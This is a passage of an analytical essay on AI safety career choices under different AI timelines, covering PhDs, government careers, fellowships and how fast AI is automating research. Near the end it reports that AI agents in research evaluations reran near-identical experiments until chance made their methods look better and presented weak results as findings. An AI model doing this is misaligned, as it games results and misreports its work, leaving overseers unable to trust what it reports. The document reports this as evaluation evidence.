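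For people who need a visa, the alternatives to a PhD are the jobs they could legally take. 80,000 Hours notes that technical safety work is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, so someone who can't work in the United States or Britain has far fewer options. A PhD offers several years of stable employment or funding, and many people from abroad take this route. According to NCSES, 58% of the people who received American computer science doctorates in 2024 held temporary visas, though this doesn't show how many chose a PhD for the visa. With long timelines, gaining access to the United States or Britain could be worth several years even in a programme that isn't ideal. With short timelines, a remote job or one at home may be better, especially if the PhD has nothing to do with safety. It also matters whether a student could stay in the country after quitting, because the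 argument often made for PhDs, that they are easy to leave, doesn't apply to someone whose visa depends on staying enrolled.

A student two years from finishing has already put in most of the time. On Gleave's schedule, she should now be working mostly on her own ideas, so the last two years are the best training for a lead. If her research is useful for safety, she should normally finish, even with fairly short timelines. If it isn't, finishing would have to improve her later work by about 25% to be worthwhile on Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve. The degree alone probably won't do that in a field that cares little about credentials. It could if she wants to be a professor, which requires a PhD, or to work in governance, where Wehner thinks it adds credibility. With long timelines, the improvement needed is only about 8%, so finishing is usually sensible unless she is miserable or has an exceptional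 offer. Wehner thinks many more students should quit, and that some stay because leaving feels like failing.

In his slides, Sohl-Dickstein mocks a researcher in almost this position, who expects AGI in three years but plans to finish a PhD in two, do a postdoc and then apply for faculty jobs. Finishing the PhD is defensible, since she would still have a year left before she expects AGI and might do good research in the meantime. It's much harder to defend starting a postdoc with one year to go, mainly to qualify for a faculty job that she doesn't expect to exist in its present form.

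## Do policy and government careers call for a different answer?

Unlike a PhD student, who is mostly preparing for later work, a junior official is already doing the job. Someone who joins a government department in 2027 might help a little in her first year and much more in her tenth. So people in policy choose less often between training and working than between being promoted slowly inside government and taking a job outside it that could matter within months. The evidence is mostly official documents and news reports about hiring, plus one adviser's guess about the value of seniority and people's impressions of who has influence.

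### How influence builds

Most American civil servants are on a pay scale called the General Schedule, which has 15 grades. The top grade, GS-15, includes heads of policy offices, programme managers and people who oversee spending. A graduate with a master's degree often starts at GS-9, and officials have traditionally had to spend at least a year in a grade before moving up. Getting from GS-9 to GS-15 takes five promotions, so it takes at least five years, and most who get there take much longer.

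Besides rank, an official needs a security clearance to see classified work on AI, and LawAI's *US Tech Force* puts the usual wait for a new hire at two to six months or more. She also has to learn procedure, such as which offices must approve a rule and when in the year a budget can still be changed. Colleagues have to trust her enough to show her drafts before everyone has settled on the wording. People mostly learn procedure and earn trust on the job, which helps explain why the governance employers that MATS interviewed wanted direct experience of government.

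Nobody has measured the value of all this, and Todd's figure of 10 to 100 times for a ten-year rise was an offhand guess. But we can use Lawsen's simple method to estimate how large the gain would have to be to justify the wait, assuming her work does no good before she reaches the influential job or after AI arrives. The table assumes she starts in January 2027 and gets that job ten years later. As before, the second row extends the November forecast by halving the remaining chance every five years, as an illustration.

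| Forecast | Chance that AI arrives after January 2037 | How much more useful the climb must make her |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 24% | 4.2 times |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026, extended | About 14% | About 7 times |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | At least 80% | At most 1.25 times |

Even Todd's lower figure is high enough for every row. If he is right, the slow climb is a good bet under forecasts that make a six-year PhD look like a bad one.

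But Todd was comparing a senior official with a new graduate, and the graduate would also become more useful over ten years of doing something else. If a decade at a think tank would make her five times as useful, reaching a government position worth 10 would only double that, which is enough for the panel's forecast but far too little for the other two. Todd was also describing someone who had reached a senior position. If one entrant in five reaches a position worth 10 and the other four become twice as useful as when they started, the average gain is 3.6 times, which again is enough only on the panel's forecast. However, the calculation treats ten years of junior and mid-level government work as worth nothing, which is clearly too harsh.

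### Why terms of office make it uneven

An official's influence also depends on who is in power. The US president appoints about 4,000 people and can dismiss them at will. These appointees usually decide whose advice gets heard. Career staff stay on when administrations change, and Congress began protecting their jobs in the late 19th century partly to keep the government running steadily through those changes, according to Michigan Public's *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026).

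Those protections have recently become weaker for senior employees. On 3 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government fire about 8,000 career employees without giving a reason. They are a tiny fraction of a workforce of about two million, but *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports that 97% of the positions are at GS-15 or above. Someone who spends ten years working up to a senior post would therefore reach the kind of job that has just lost these protections.

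The effect varies a lot between agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews other agencies' budgets and rules, has only 518 employees but put 137 positions on the list. The Department of Agriculture has more than 74,000 employees and listed 81 positions. Someone who hopes to shape AI policy from the centre of government is more exposed than someone in a large department.

The administration says the change makes officials accountable to an elected president, and that it won't use loyalty tests. Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy, told NPR that officials who can lose their jobs for delivering bad news will deliver less of it. That would be a serious problem for anyone who plans to warn a president about a dangerous AI system. Long service doesn't protect people who take political posts, either. Trump replaced the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after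 a disappointing jobs report, although she had spent more than two decades as a career economist in government.

It is too early to rule out a career in the senior civil service, because unions and other groups are challenging the order in court and a later president could reverse it. Bednar, however, thinks the list is more likely to grow, since the administration first estimated 50,000 employees and probably started small to improve its chances in court. A person who starts in 2027 will see new presidential terms begin in 2029, 2033 and 2037, so her influence will probably rise and fall several times.

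### The case for moving fast

A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay on policy careers takes nearly the opposite view from Todd's. Its writer thinks AI will probably be able to take over AI research in about four years, and sees a roughly 10% chance of this within one year.

The essay argues that ordinary career planning assumes a person earns about two "impact points" a year for 30 years or more, so it is reasonable to spend a few low-impact years at the start getting credentials. The writer expects impact to be much less evenly spread in the coming years. Most of what someone achieves in her career may come from a few short, unpredictable windows when decision-makers suddenly need answers. The essay compares this to March 2020, when governments had to work out what to do about COVID within weeks. It says that a six-year PhD before doing anything useful "seems insane" on these assumptions,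 though it calls the same PhD perfectly defensible in normal times.

Policy windows are a reason not to train only if they cluster in the next few years. If they open at random, equally often in each of the next 30 years, someone who trains for the first six will miss a fifth of them on average. She would lose the same fifth of her output if her impact were spread evenly over the 30 years, so the windows don't add to the expected loss. Whether they cluster early is mostly a question about timelines, so a reader who accepts the panel's forecast has little reason to call the PhD insane.

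Still, people who are already in place have an advantage when windows are short. LawAI says ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days. If the clearance comes after that, someone who applied in January would start between mid-June and mid-October, and a window that opened in January might have closed by then.

The pandemic is a mixed precedent. The essay itself says that some of the people who mattered most in March 2020 had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation and reacted quickly from a good position. Kate Bingham is probably the best British example of a fast rise. She was a venture capitalist with no government career when she became chair of the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought the country's vaccines, in May 2020. But she had been investing in biotechnology for almost 30 years, and she needed people inside government who knew how to set up the job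 she did. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser since 2018, had helped to create the taskforce. In the United States, Peter Marks, who had worked at the Food and Drug Administration since 2012, helped to conceive the vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed.

An outsider also seems able to enter government very quickly if somebody senior wants her there. Officials have sometimes cleared political appointees within weeks or even days in a crisis, and LawAI says waits shrink like this when staff know that the head of their agency or the White House cares about the case.

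The essay claims that a motivated newcomer can become a top expert on a narrow policy question in about 12 months. The writer has seen many people do it and thinks they were smart but not extraordinary. This is personal observation, and the essay doesn't name these people or count those who tried and failed. But its explanation is plausible. Many AI policy questions are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and a focused person could read almost everything written on some of them in a few months.

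That makes her an expert, but it doesn't give her influence. A newcomer who knows more than anyone about, say, how to verify what a data centre is doing still needs an official who will read her memo and knows which bill or rule it could go into. Todd's one named example of someone who moved into AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, had learned how policy works before she specialised. She studied philosophy, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, and then moved into AI ethics and policy. She now heads AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and TIME has listed her among the 100 most influential people in AI.

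The field probably needs both people who advance quickly and people who advance slowly, and the first group depends on the second more than the reverse. Someone who wants to rise quickly should spend much of her first year getting to know officials, as well as reading.

### Getting in since 2025

Entry to the US government has become harder for policy generalists and, in some ways, easier for technologists. Trump froze federal hiring on 20 January 2025. An order that October, the White House's *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (2025), in effect extended the freeze indefinitely, according to Government Executive (2025). Agencies can now fill most vacancies only if a committee of senior officials approves. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, tells agencies in its *Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability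 in Federal Hiring* to have a non-career official chair the committee. The order exempts national security jobs and the president's own executive office, so a post treating AI as a security threat may be easier to get than one at a science agency. Federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics.

In February 2025, Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, the best-known graduate route, which recruited people with advanced degrees and was meant to turn some of them into leaders. Agencies dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025). Even before that, about half the finalists in the programme's last ten years didn't get a federal job, partly because agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for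 each one they hired. Still, anyone repeating Levin's calculation for a master's in public policy should probably assume a smaller boost without the programme.

Its nearest replacement, the US Tech Force, is for technologists. OPM announced it in December 2025, aiming to hire about 1,000 people a year, mostly early in their careers, for one to two years. The old programme picked 825 finalists in 2024 and, at its usual rate, would have placed about 410 of them. The Tech Force can skip much of the normal hiring procedure, and a Tech Force vacancy on USAJOBS, the government's jobs site, has no education requirement. OPM sent agencies its first lists of candidates in March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026).

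LawAI found that the programme focuses more on modernising old government computer systems than on testing advanced AI models, which is a drawback for someone worried about AI risk. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is responsible for that testing. The jobs are also temporary, which makes it hard to build the seniority that Todd has in mind. Newhouse (2026) reported in November, in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, that a House bill would give these recruits a faster route to permanent posts, but the bill isn't law.

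OPM now wants many more young people in the federal workforce, where only 7% of employees are under 30. In *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, Kupor (2026) tells agencies that at least 33% of next year's outside hires should be early in their careers, and that they should reserve posts for AI and other technology staff. He also asks them to put new jobs outside Washington where they can, which would make it harder for people in those jobs to meet policymakers. The early-career network that OPM launched in March covers finance, human resources, engineering, project management and procurement, but not policy, according to the Washington Examiner's list.

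Young people seem less interested in federal jobs than the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) would like. Newhouse (2026), in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*, describes OPM's director and the transportation secretary urging students in Texas to consider federal careers despite the cuts. Less competition would help an applicant who still wants a federal job. The "AI Force" that Trump floated in September is a poor basis for her plans, though, because he gave few details. Graham (2026), in *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*, pointed out that he said little about what it would do or where it would sit.

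Britain has kept its main graduate scheme, the Fast Stream, but is changing the rules around it. In July 2026 the government announced a rapid review of the scheme and a new recruitment model that will "emphasise skills and expertise" (Civil Service World, *Civil service recruitment*, 2026). In August it added a pilot version of the Fast Stream and widened a programme for future leaders (Civil Service World, *'High-performing' civil servants to be seconded into mayoral authorities*, 2026). The think tank Re:State wants to go further, and proposes a scheme that would pay mid-career recruits £90,000 from their first day and make them deputy directors after two years (Civil Service World, *Think tank sets out vision for new 'Mid-Career Fast Stream'*, 2026). If ministers adopted it, an experienced engineer or lawyer could reach a senior post before 2030, and the best plan for many people would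 be to build expertise outside government first.

Technical people can also apply directly to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and hires specialists without requiring them to work their way up through the general civil service. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces much of the EU's AI Act, has also hired specialists on fixed-term contracts. Becoming a permanent EU official takes longer because candidates must first pass an open competition. This can take a year or more, and passing puts them on a reserve list but doesn't guarantee a job. Administrators, the grade of staff who work on policy, need a university degree.

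Few government jobs formally require more education than that. Legal posts require a law degree, and some posts for economists and scientists require a degree in the subject. A PhD can help someone be taken seriously on a technical question, but most policy employers look for experience, which she can start gaining immediately. This is the main difference between policy and research, where a future lead may have good reasons to spend five years as a student.

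### Which route fits which forecast?

Besides government departments, the main places to do this work are legislative staffs, think tanks and the policy teams of AI companies. Nobody has measured how long newcomers to each take to affect a real decision, so the times in the table are rough judgements based on how each job works. The table assumes an American career.

| Route | Time to first influence | After a change of government |
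|---|---|---|
| Legislative staff | A few months to two years | A new president doesn't remove them, but they lose the job if their employer loses the seat, and much of their influence if the party loses its majority |
| Executive agency | Six months or more to get in, then usually several years | Most career staff keep their jobs, though new leaders may ignore their work and can now dismiss many of the most senior |
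| Think tank | A few months on a new and narrow question | The job usually survives, but access to officials may not |
| AI company policy team | Weeks or months after joining, for someone with experience | The job survives, and the company will still want to talk to whoever is in power |

Congressional offices are small, so a junior aide can handle a whole subject for a member. She may be drafting questions for an AI hearing while someone her age at an agency is waiting for a security clearance. But she also has to cover several other subjects, and her job depends on her employer keeping the seat. House members face election every two years, so an aide who starts with one in January 2027 can count on that seat until January 2029, when the current presidential term also ends.

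Think tanks suit the essay's twelve-month expert best, because they can publish on a question as soon as it comes up. Todd told 80,000 Hours that people can get into policy and government roles in just a couple of months. That is plausible for a think tank but too fast for most federal agencies unless somebody speeds up the process. But an expert at a think tank has no authority of her own, and a group with close ties to one party may have to wait years for its readers to return to office.

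An AI company's policy team is closest to the decisions if advanced AI arrives very soon, since the company may have to decide how to use a dangerous system before any government has a rule for it. These teams mostly want experienced people, and outsiders may discount what they say because the company pays them. An employee also has much less influence when her advice conflicts with the company's commercial interests. This route makes most sense for an experienced person who expects advanced AI soon and has reason to think the company will listen to her.

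Agency jobs look best on medium and long timelines, and on a medium timeline they can be useful before a full ten years of advancement. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, AI was more likely to match top experts during the next presidential term, from 2029 to 2033, than during any other. Someone who entered at GS-9 in the middle of 2027 could reach GS-13 by the middle of 2030 if she earned a promotion every year. She wouldn't be running a policy office, but she would have a clearance and three years of contacts, and she would know which officials to call when there was a chance to influence policy. If AI didn't match top experts until 2045, she would have time for the full ten years of advancement.

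If her forecast puts most of the chance of advanced AI before 2029, she should probably start in Congress or at a think tank instead. She could still move into an agency later, and if a future president's team liked her work, she might enter as a political appointee and skip most of the grades.

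## Can short programmes replace long training?

A newcomer can start work now only if somebody will hire her, and few have an offer like the graduate's. Many try to enter the field through a fellowship, which usually takes months instead of years. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, even if the graduate produced nothing during a three-month fellowship, it would make up for the lost time by making her about 3% more effective for the rest of her career. The hard parts are getting a place and finding a job afterwards. Most of the evidence on both comes from the programmes themselves, which have an interest in looking successful, and from interviews with employers.

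### What fellows do

The next MATS research fellowship runs for 12 weeks from 19 January 2027, in Berkeley and London. Each fellow has a mentor, often from a leading AI company or safety organisation, and a research manager. MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and gives technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing power.

Anthropic's programme lasts four months. Its researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow develops one with a mentor, aiming to publish work such as a paper. The stipend is $3,850 a week, or a little over $65,000 in total, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. But according to its advert for the mid-2026 cohorts, applicants had to be fluent in Python. They also needed existing permission to work in the United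 States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic couldn't sponsor visas for fellows, whereas MATS helps with American visas.

Policy fellowships are closer to ordinary jobs. The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical expertise in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Fellows first get ten weeks of part-time remote training and a mentor, and they don't need policy experience, according to Rutgers. The 2026 pay was $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows (*2026 Horizon Fellowship*). TechCongress, a similar programme, placed 15 technologists in House and Senate offices this year, where they advise on subjects such as AI and export controls (*Where They're Serving*). GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* was shorter, offering $21,000 for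 three months in Washington.

A policy fellowship can replace a degree more easily than a research fellowship can. Levin's master's student spends two years learning about policy before she has any impact. A Horizon fellow could spend the same two years in a congressional office, learning on the job and earning a salary.

Short programmes compare much less well with long training for research. In 2025, MATS promised fellows at least an hour a week with their mentor, which would come to about 12 hours over the current 12-week programme. Gleave's PhD student gets that kind of feedback every week for five years. In twelve weeks, a fellow can finish a small project and find out whether she likes research, but she probably can't learn to choose projects well.

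### How hard is it to get in?

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied to MATS in summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) got offers. About 6.4% of people who chose the empirical research track got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy, though applicants could choose several tracks. Many other research fellowships are even harder to get into.

Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on an application to MATS, including a work test, and not getting in. Applicants can reuse much of that work in other applications. Someone who applied to five programmes with a 5% chance at each would have a 23% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. But programmes look for similar qualities and the strongest applicants collect several offers,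 so a typical applicant's chance is probably lower.

A rejected applicant can try again. About 26% of the summer applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Returning applicants did better overall, mainly because more got through the early stages. Some had presumably improved, but people who came close the first time are also more likely to reapply.

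Short programmes also involve a long wait between applying and starting. MATS closed applications for its January programme on 6 September, four and a half months before the programme starts. Horizon closed applications on 30 August for jobs that begin by August 2027. Someone who decides in December 2026 to enter AI safety has missed both deadlines. The graduate would therefore be foolish to turn down her job in the hope of getting a fellowship later, unless the job is bad.

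There are no good field-wide figures on applicants per job. The 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, based on anecdotes, that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. It also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. So a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that there are too many qualified people, though it does mean that most people who want to start now can't do so through the best-known programmes.

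### Where do fellows end up?

MATS has 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 are working in AI safety or security. It earlier reported 80% for people who took part before 2025. A small drop isn't surprising, since newer alumni have had less time to find a job.

An older survey of MATS alumni, which Richards reported in 2024, covers the first four programmes and gives more detail about its method. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay instead looked up more than 600 current and former fellows from nine programmes. Horizon's figures come from its job advert, *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*.

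| Source | Who it covers | Time since the fellowship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2026 | Several months to more than four years | 75% work in AI safety or security |
| Richards, 2024 | 72 alumni, a 46% response rate | Roughly six months to two years | 49% employed or interning in alignment, 29% doing independent research |
| *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | More than 600 people from nine programmes, some still taking part | Mixed | About 80% still in AI safety (preliminary) |
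| Anthropic, 2026 | Past cohorts; more than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Up to about a year and a half | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time, and over 65% published work |
| Horizon, 2026 | More than 80 fellows placed since 2022 | Up to about four years | A "large majority" stay in policy and public service |

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but more than a third of those were independent researchers. This matters to anyone who needs a salary, because some independent researchers have good grants while others are between jobs. The response rate was also low, so the share of all alumni working on alignment could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90%, if all of them were.

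Anthropic's figures measure different things from the better-looking ones in its earlier advert, which said that over 80% of fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time offers. A fellow can write a paper without publishing it, or receive an offer and turn it down. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish.

*2026 Horizon Fellowship* gives a more impressive figure, that over 90% of Horizon alumni move into full-time government roles. The advert's vaguer claim is safer to use, especially since some fellows work at think tanks. Horizon also reports that 100% of its fellows get a placement. That is reassuring for someone with an offer, but the placement is part of the fellowship, so the figure isn't evidence about what happens afterwards.

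The 80% in Clay's data can't apply to fellows as a whole. If 80% of this year's 2,000 or more research fellows stayed, at least 1,600 people would join a field that had the equivalent of only about 600 full-time technical workers in 2025. Some fellows already have jobs in the field, some do two fellowships, and others go into policy, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap. Clay partly relied on quick personal judgements about who counted as working in AI safety. Clay's nine programmes are also among the more advanced ones, so a fellow at a short remote programme should expect worse odds of staying in the field.

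### Would they have got there anyway?

Even a perfect count of alumni wouldn't show how much a fellowship helped them, because programmes choose people who already seem likely to become good researchers. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that MATS alumni are "overdetermined to be great researchers", though he also credited the references they get from well-known mentors. About 30% of alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

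In a 2025 MATS survey of alumni, 32 of the 123 respondents said that better research or technical skills had helped them, which was the most common answer. But 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 contacts and 21 a mentor's reference, so much of the perceived benefit came from becoming easier to hire. The survey was optional and mostly reached successful alumni, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound.

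A better test would compare the last people a programme accepted with the first people it rejected. Their abilities should be similar, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. Researchers have studied science grants and start-up accelerators this way. An evaluation specialist checked 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026 and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group.

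MATS has most of what it needs to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. MATS (2026) found that application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test that strongly predicted who got in didn't predict those ratings at all. This is partly because only admitted applicants were rated, which makes any link harder to detect. Still, the results suggest that mostly luck separates applicants just above the admission cutoff from those just below it.

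The summer 2026 programme also had a waiting list of 63 people. If MATS compared the share of them working in the field after 18 months with the share among the 126 people who received offers, it could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. Detecting a smaller difference would require combining data from several cohorts or programmes.

Kidd has objected to a stricter test, in which MATS would choose randomly among good applicants. Mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, and Kidd thinks there are too few years left to risk a weaker cohort. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but following up applicants MATS has already rejected wouldn't affect any cohort. Others point out that a few exceptional fellows may account for most of a programme's impact, and that a comparison near the cut-off would miss them. However, those fellows are also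 the most likely to have succeeded without help.

A fellowship can help someone's career by getting her a job, but the field gains very little if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. Finding out whether that is the case would require asking employers who their second choice was.

### The three-month plan

An adviser at 80,000 Hours, who has talked to hundreds of people hoping to reduce AI risk, thinks that efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can make the switch within three months. The plan goes roughly like this:

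1. Read for a couple of dozen hours, until you could spend half an hour discussing the main problems and some possible solutions with a professional.
2. Try small projects that take a weekend or a few evenings, to find out what you're good at and enjoy.
3. Apply for fellowships and jobs, with perhaps a quarter of your applications going to dream jobs, half to your main target and the rest to safer jobs that build skills.
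4. Talk to people in the field, and visit or move to a city such as San Francisco, London or Washington if you can.
5. Publish your work and ask for feedback on it early.

The reading is easy to fit in, since half an hour a day for three months comes to about 45 hours. How long it takes to get hired is much less certain. The wait between applying to MATS and starting is longer than three months, so the plan can work in that time only for someone who gets a job directly or finds a programme with a quicker process.

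The adviser adds that people without much relevant experience may first need to spend a year or so building skills in a job outside AI safety, such as software engineering or work for a member of Congress. So the three-month claim is fairly plausible for an experienced engineer or congressional aide, who mainly needs to learn about AI risk and meet people. For a new graduate with no projects to show, three months is closer to a best case. The adviser says that almost everyone they advised who found work followed these steps, but doesn't say how many people followed them and didn't find work.

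Moving to a hub is the most expensive step, and its value depends on how much organisations are hiring. Kidd recommends the San Francisco Bay Area to anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job. But he remembers that many hopeful people went there in the summer of 2022, when funding was plentiful, and very few got jobs. He thinks they were about two years too early.

### What employers still can't find

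Short research programmes are best at producing research contributors. Technical organisations interviewed by MATS Research mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, and fellows spend three months doing much the same work. Employers also get a reference from a mentor they trust. But some employers complained that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Leading AI companies tend to move their own engineers into jobs that involve building safety methods into their products.

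Experienced people are harder to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers, senior operations staff, people with political experience and information security specialists among the gaps. It also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety.

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run talent programmes, talked to about 30 senior leaders and concluded that the field now needs generalists more than researchers. They were launching a residency for generalists at the time, so they had a reason to emphasise this gap. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* suggests that there may be plenty of keen junior generalists, and that the real shortage is of people with years of experience in areas like management or communications. That fits the reports of hundreds of unsuitable applicants for each job.

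Short programmes may be most useful to people who already have long training elsewhere, such as an experienced operations director, who can learn about AI safety in three months. A fellowship can't replace the ten years of management experience that a 22-year-old lacks.

### Finishing without an offer

Most research fellows who don't have a job when their fellowship ends can extend it. More than 80% of the MATS fellows who apply for an extension get one, for another six to 12 months at $7,680 a month. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, offers up to six more months and accepted about 90% of extension requests in its last cohort. Extensions give fellows time to finish a paper and look for work, and they may do useful research in the meantime.

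Clay found that just over 10% of fellows had done a second fellowship, including about 7% of those from MATS and 20% of those from ERA, a programme in Cambridge. Clay thought this looked inefficient. It might be fine for someone changing fields, who may need six months instead of three. But a person on her third fellowship has good reason to ask her mentors whether anyone is likely to hire her.

People who never get a place have less support. According to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, programmes often send the same rejection letter to everyone, including applicants they would have accepted if they'd had room. Such an applicant may conclude that she isn't good enough and leave the field. She would do well to ask how close she came, although not every programme will answer.

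In August 2026, MATS announced a residency of six to 24 months for up to 30 people a year. One track is for experienced people who need time to build a record in AI safety, including MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a leading AI company. Another is a two-year research post for people who want an alternative to a PhD. A fellow who did the 12-week programme, a one-year extension and then a two-year residency would spend more than three years in these programmes, about as long as a short European PhD.

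However, the residency isn't for beginners. Applicants for the two-year post don't need a PhD or publications, but MATS asks them for evidence that they can make progress on an open-ended problem on their own. Someone who can already do that has learned much of what a future research lead would do a PhD to learn.

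## Will the skills still be worth having when training ends?

Anyone who trains, whether for three months or six years, assumes that people will still need the skill when she finishes. AI will probably learn some kinds of work years before others, so a graduate could finish her PhD before advanced AI arrives, while people still have plenty to do, and find that AI already does what she spent five years learning. The break-even calculations for a PhD left out this risk, because they counted the training as useful until advanced AI arrived.

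AI can also make a skill more valuable by automating only part of a job. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd gives the example of radiology. He says that employment in the field is up and that American radiologists earn about $500,000 a year on average, even though people have long predicted that AI would replace them because it is so good at recognising images. He attributes this to radiologists spending only about a third of their time analysing images. They spend much of the rest on things AI can't yet do, such as talking to patients and working out whether to trust a scan.

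Todd gave no source for these figures, but the arithmetic is reasonable. If AI did the image analysis instantly, a radiologist could handle 1.5 times as many cases. Todd estimates a gain of 20–30%, which would require AI to save 50–70% of the time radiologists spend on images. The salary is weaker evidence, because Todd didn't say what radiologists earned before AI.

If AI does a fraction *a* of a job and a person does the rest, she can do 1/(1 − *a*) times as much. That is 1.5 times as much when AI does a third of the job, 10 times when it does 90% and 100 times when it does 99%, but once AI does the whole job, employers no longer need her. A skill can therefore be most valuable shortly before it becomes worthless. For its value to rise this way, employers must also want the extra output. Todd thinks they often will, though less so in a field like accounting, where most people need their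 accounts done only once a year.

The number of jobs in an occupation can keep growing for years after part of the work is automated. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed, but that made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. By Todd's account, the number of tellers rose for another 20 years, until people started banking on their phones.

AI might take over a job in less than 20 years. Todd imagines an AI that can do 0.5% of a job in the first year and improves eightfold every year. It could do 4% in the second year, 32% in the third and almost all of it in the fourth, when someone who began a PhD in the first year would still be a student. Eightfold is the top of Todd's range, though. If the share only doubled each year, it would take nearly eight years to get from 0.5% to the whole job.

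The break-even formula can account for this risk. Suppose training helps with only half of the useful work a person does afterwards, because AI then takes over the skill. To break even, the training must improve her work twice as much during that half. For a six-year PhD during which she does half as much useful work as she would in a job, the break-even boost rises from about 40% to 80% on Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, and from 13% to 27% on the panel's forecast.

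### What can AI already do in research?

Research involves writing code, designing experiments, and deciding which questions are worth asking. AI is at a different stage in each.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested experiment design separately from coding. Models and human experts were given eight AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data. The model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two tried each problem, and only the best human attempt counted.

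Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, meaning it typically reached the same score with less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

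That is bad news for someone planning to spend years learning to run experiments on well-defined problems. But the models' advantage is smaller by other measures. Regardless of how much computing they used, the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. The problems also had a clear score and quick feedback, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance.

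The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and ignored any later gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. None of the experts' submissions contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified.

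TasteVal didn't test whether models can choose a problem, and models have done much worse when they had to manage a whole project. In an Epoch AI experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way of refining an already trained AI. Epoch compared their methods with a recent one invented by people, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% without adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved almost nothing. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation made their methods look better, so people had to check everything they reported.

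This was a single comparison with one good human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of task. They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each one. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

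The agents did all the engineering without help, but they lacked the judgement to see when they had answered the question. They tested reasonable ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times, and none of those reviews recommended acceptance.

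These results are compatible with TasteVal's. They suggest that models are good at improving a number chosen for them, and much worse at deciding what to find out. However, part of the difference between the results is due to the age of the models. Kirgis and colleagues mainly used Opus 4.8, which was slightly less efficient than the best experts in TasteVal, and Opus 5.5 might not fail in the same way.

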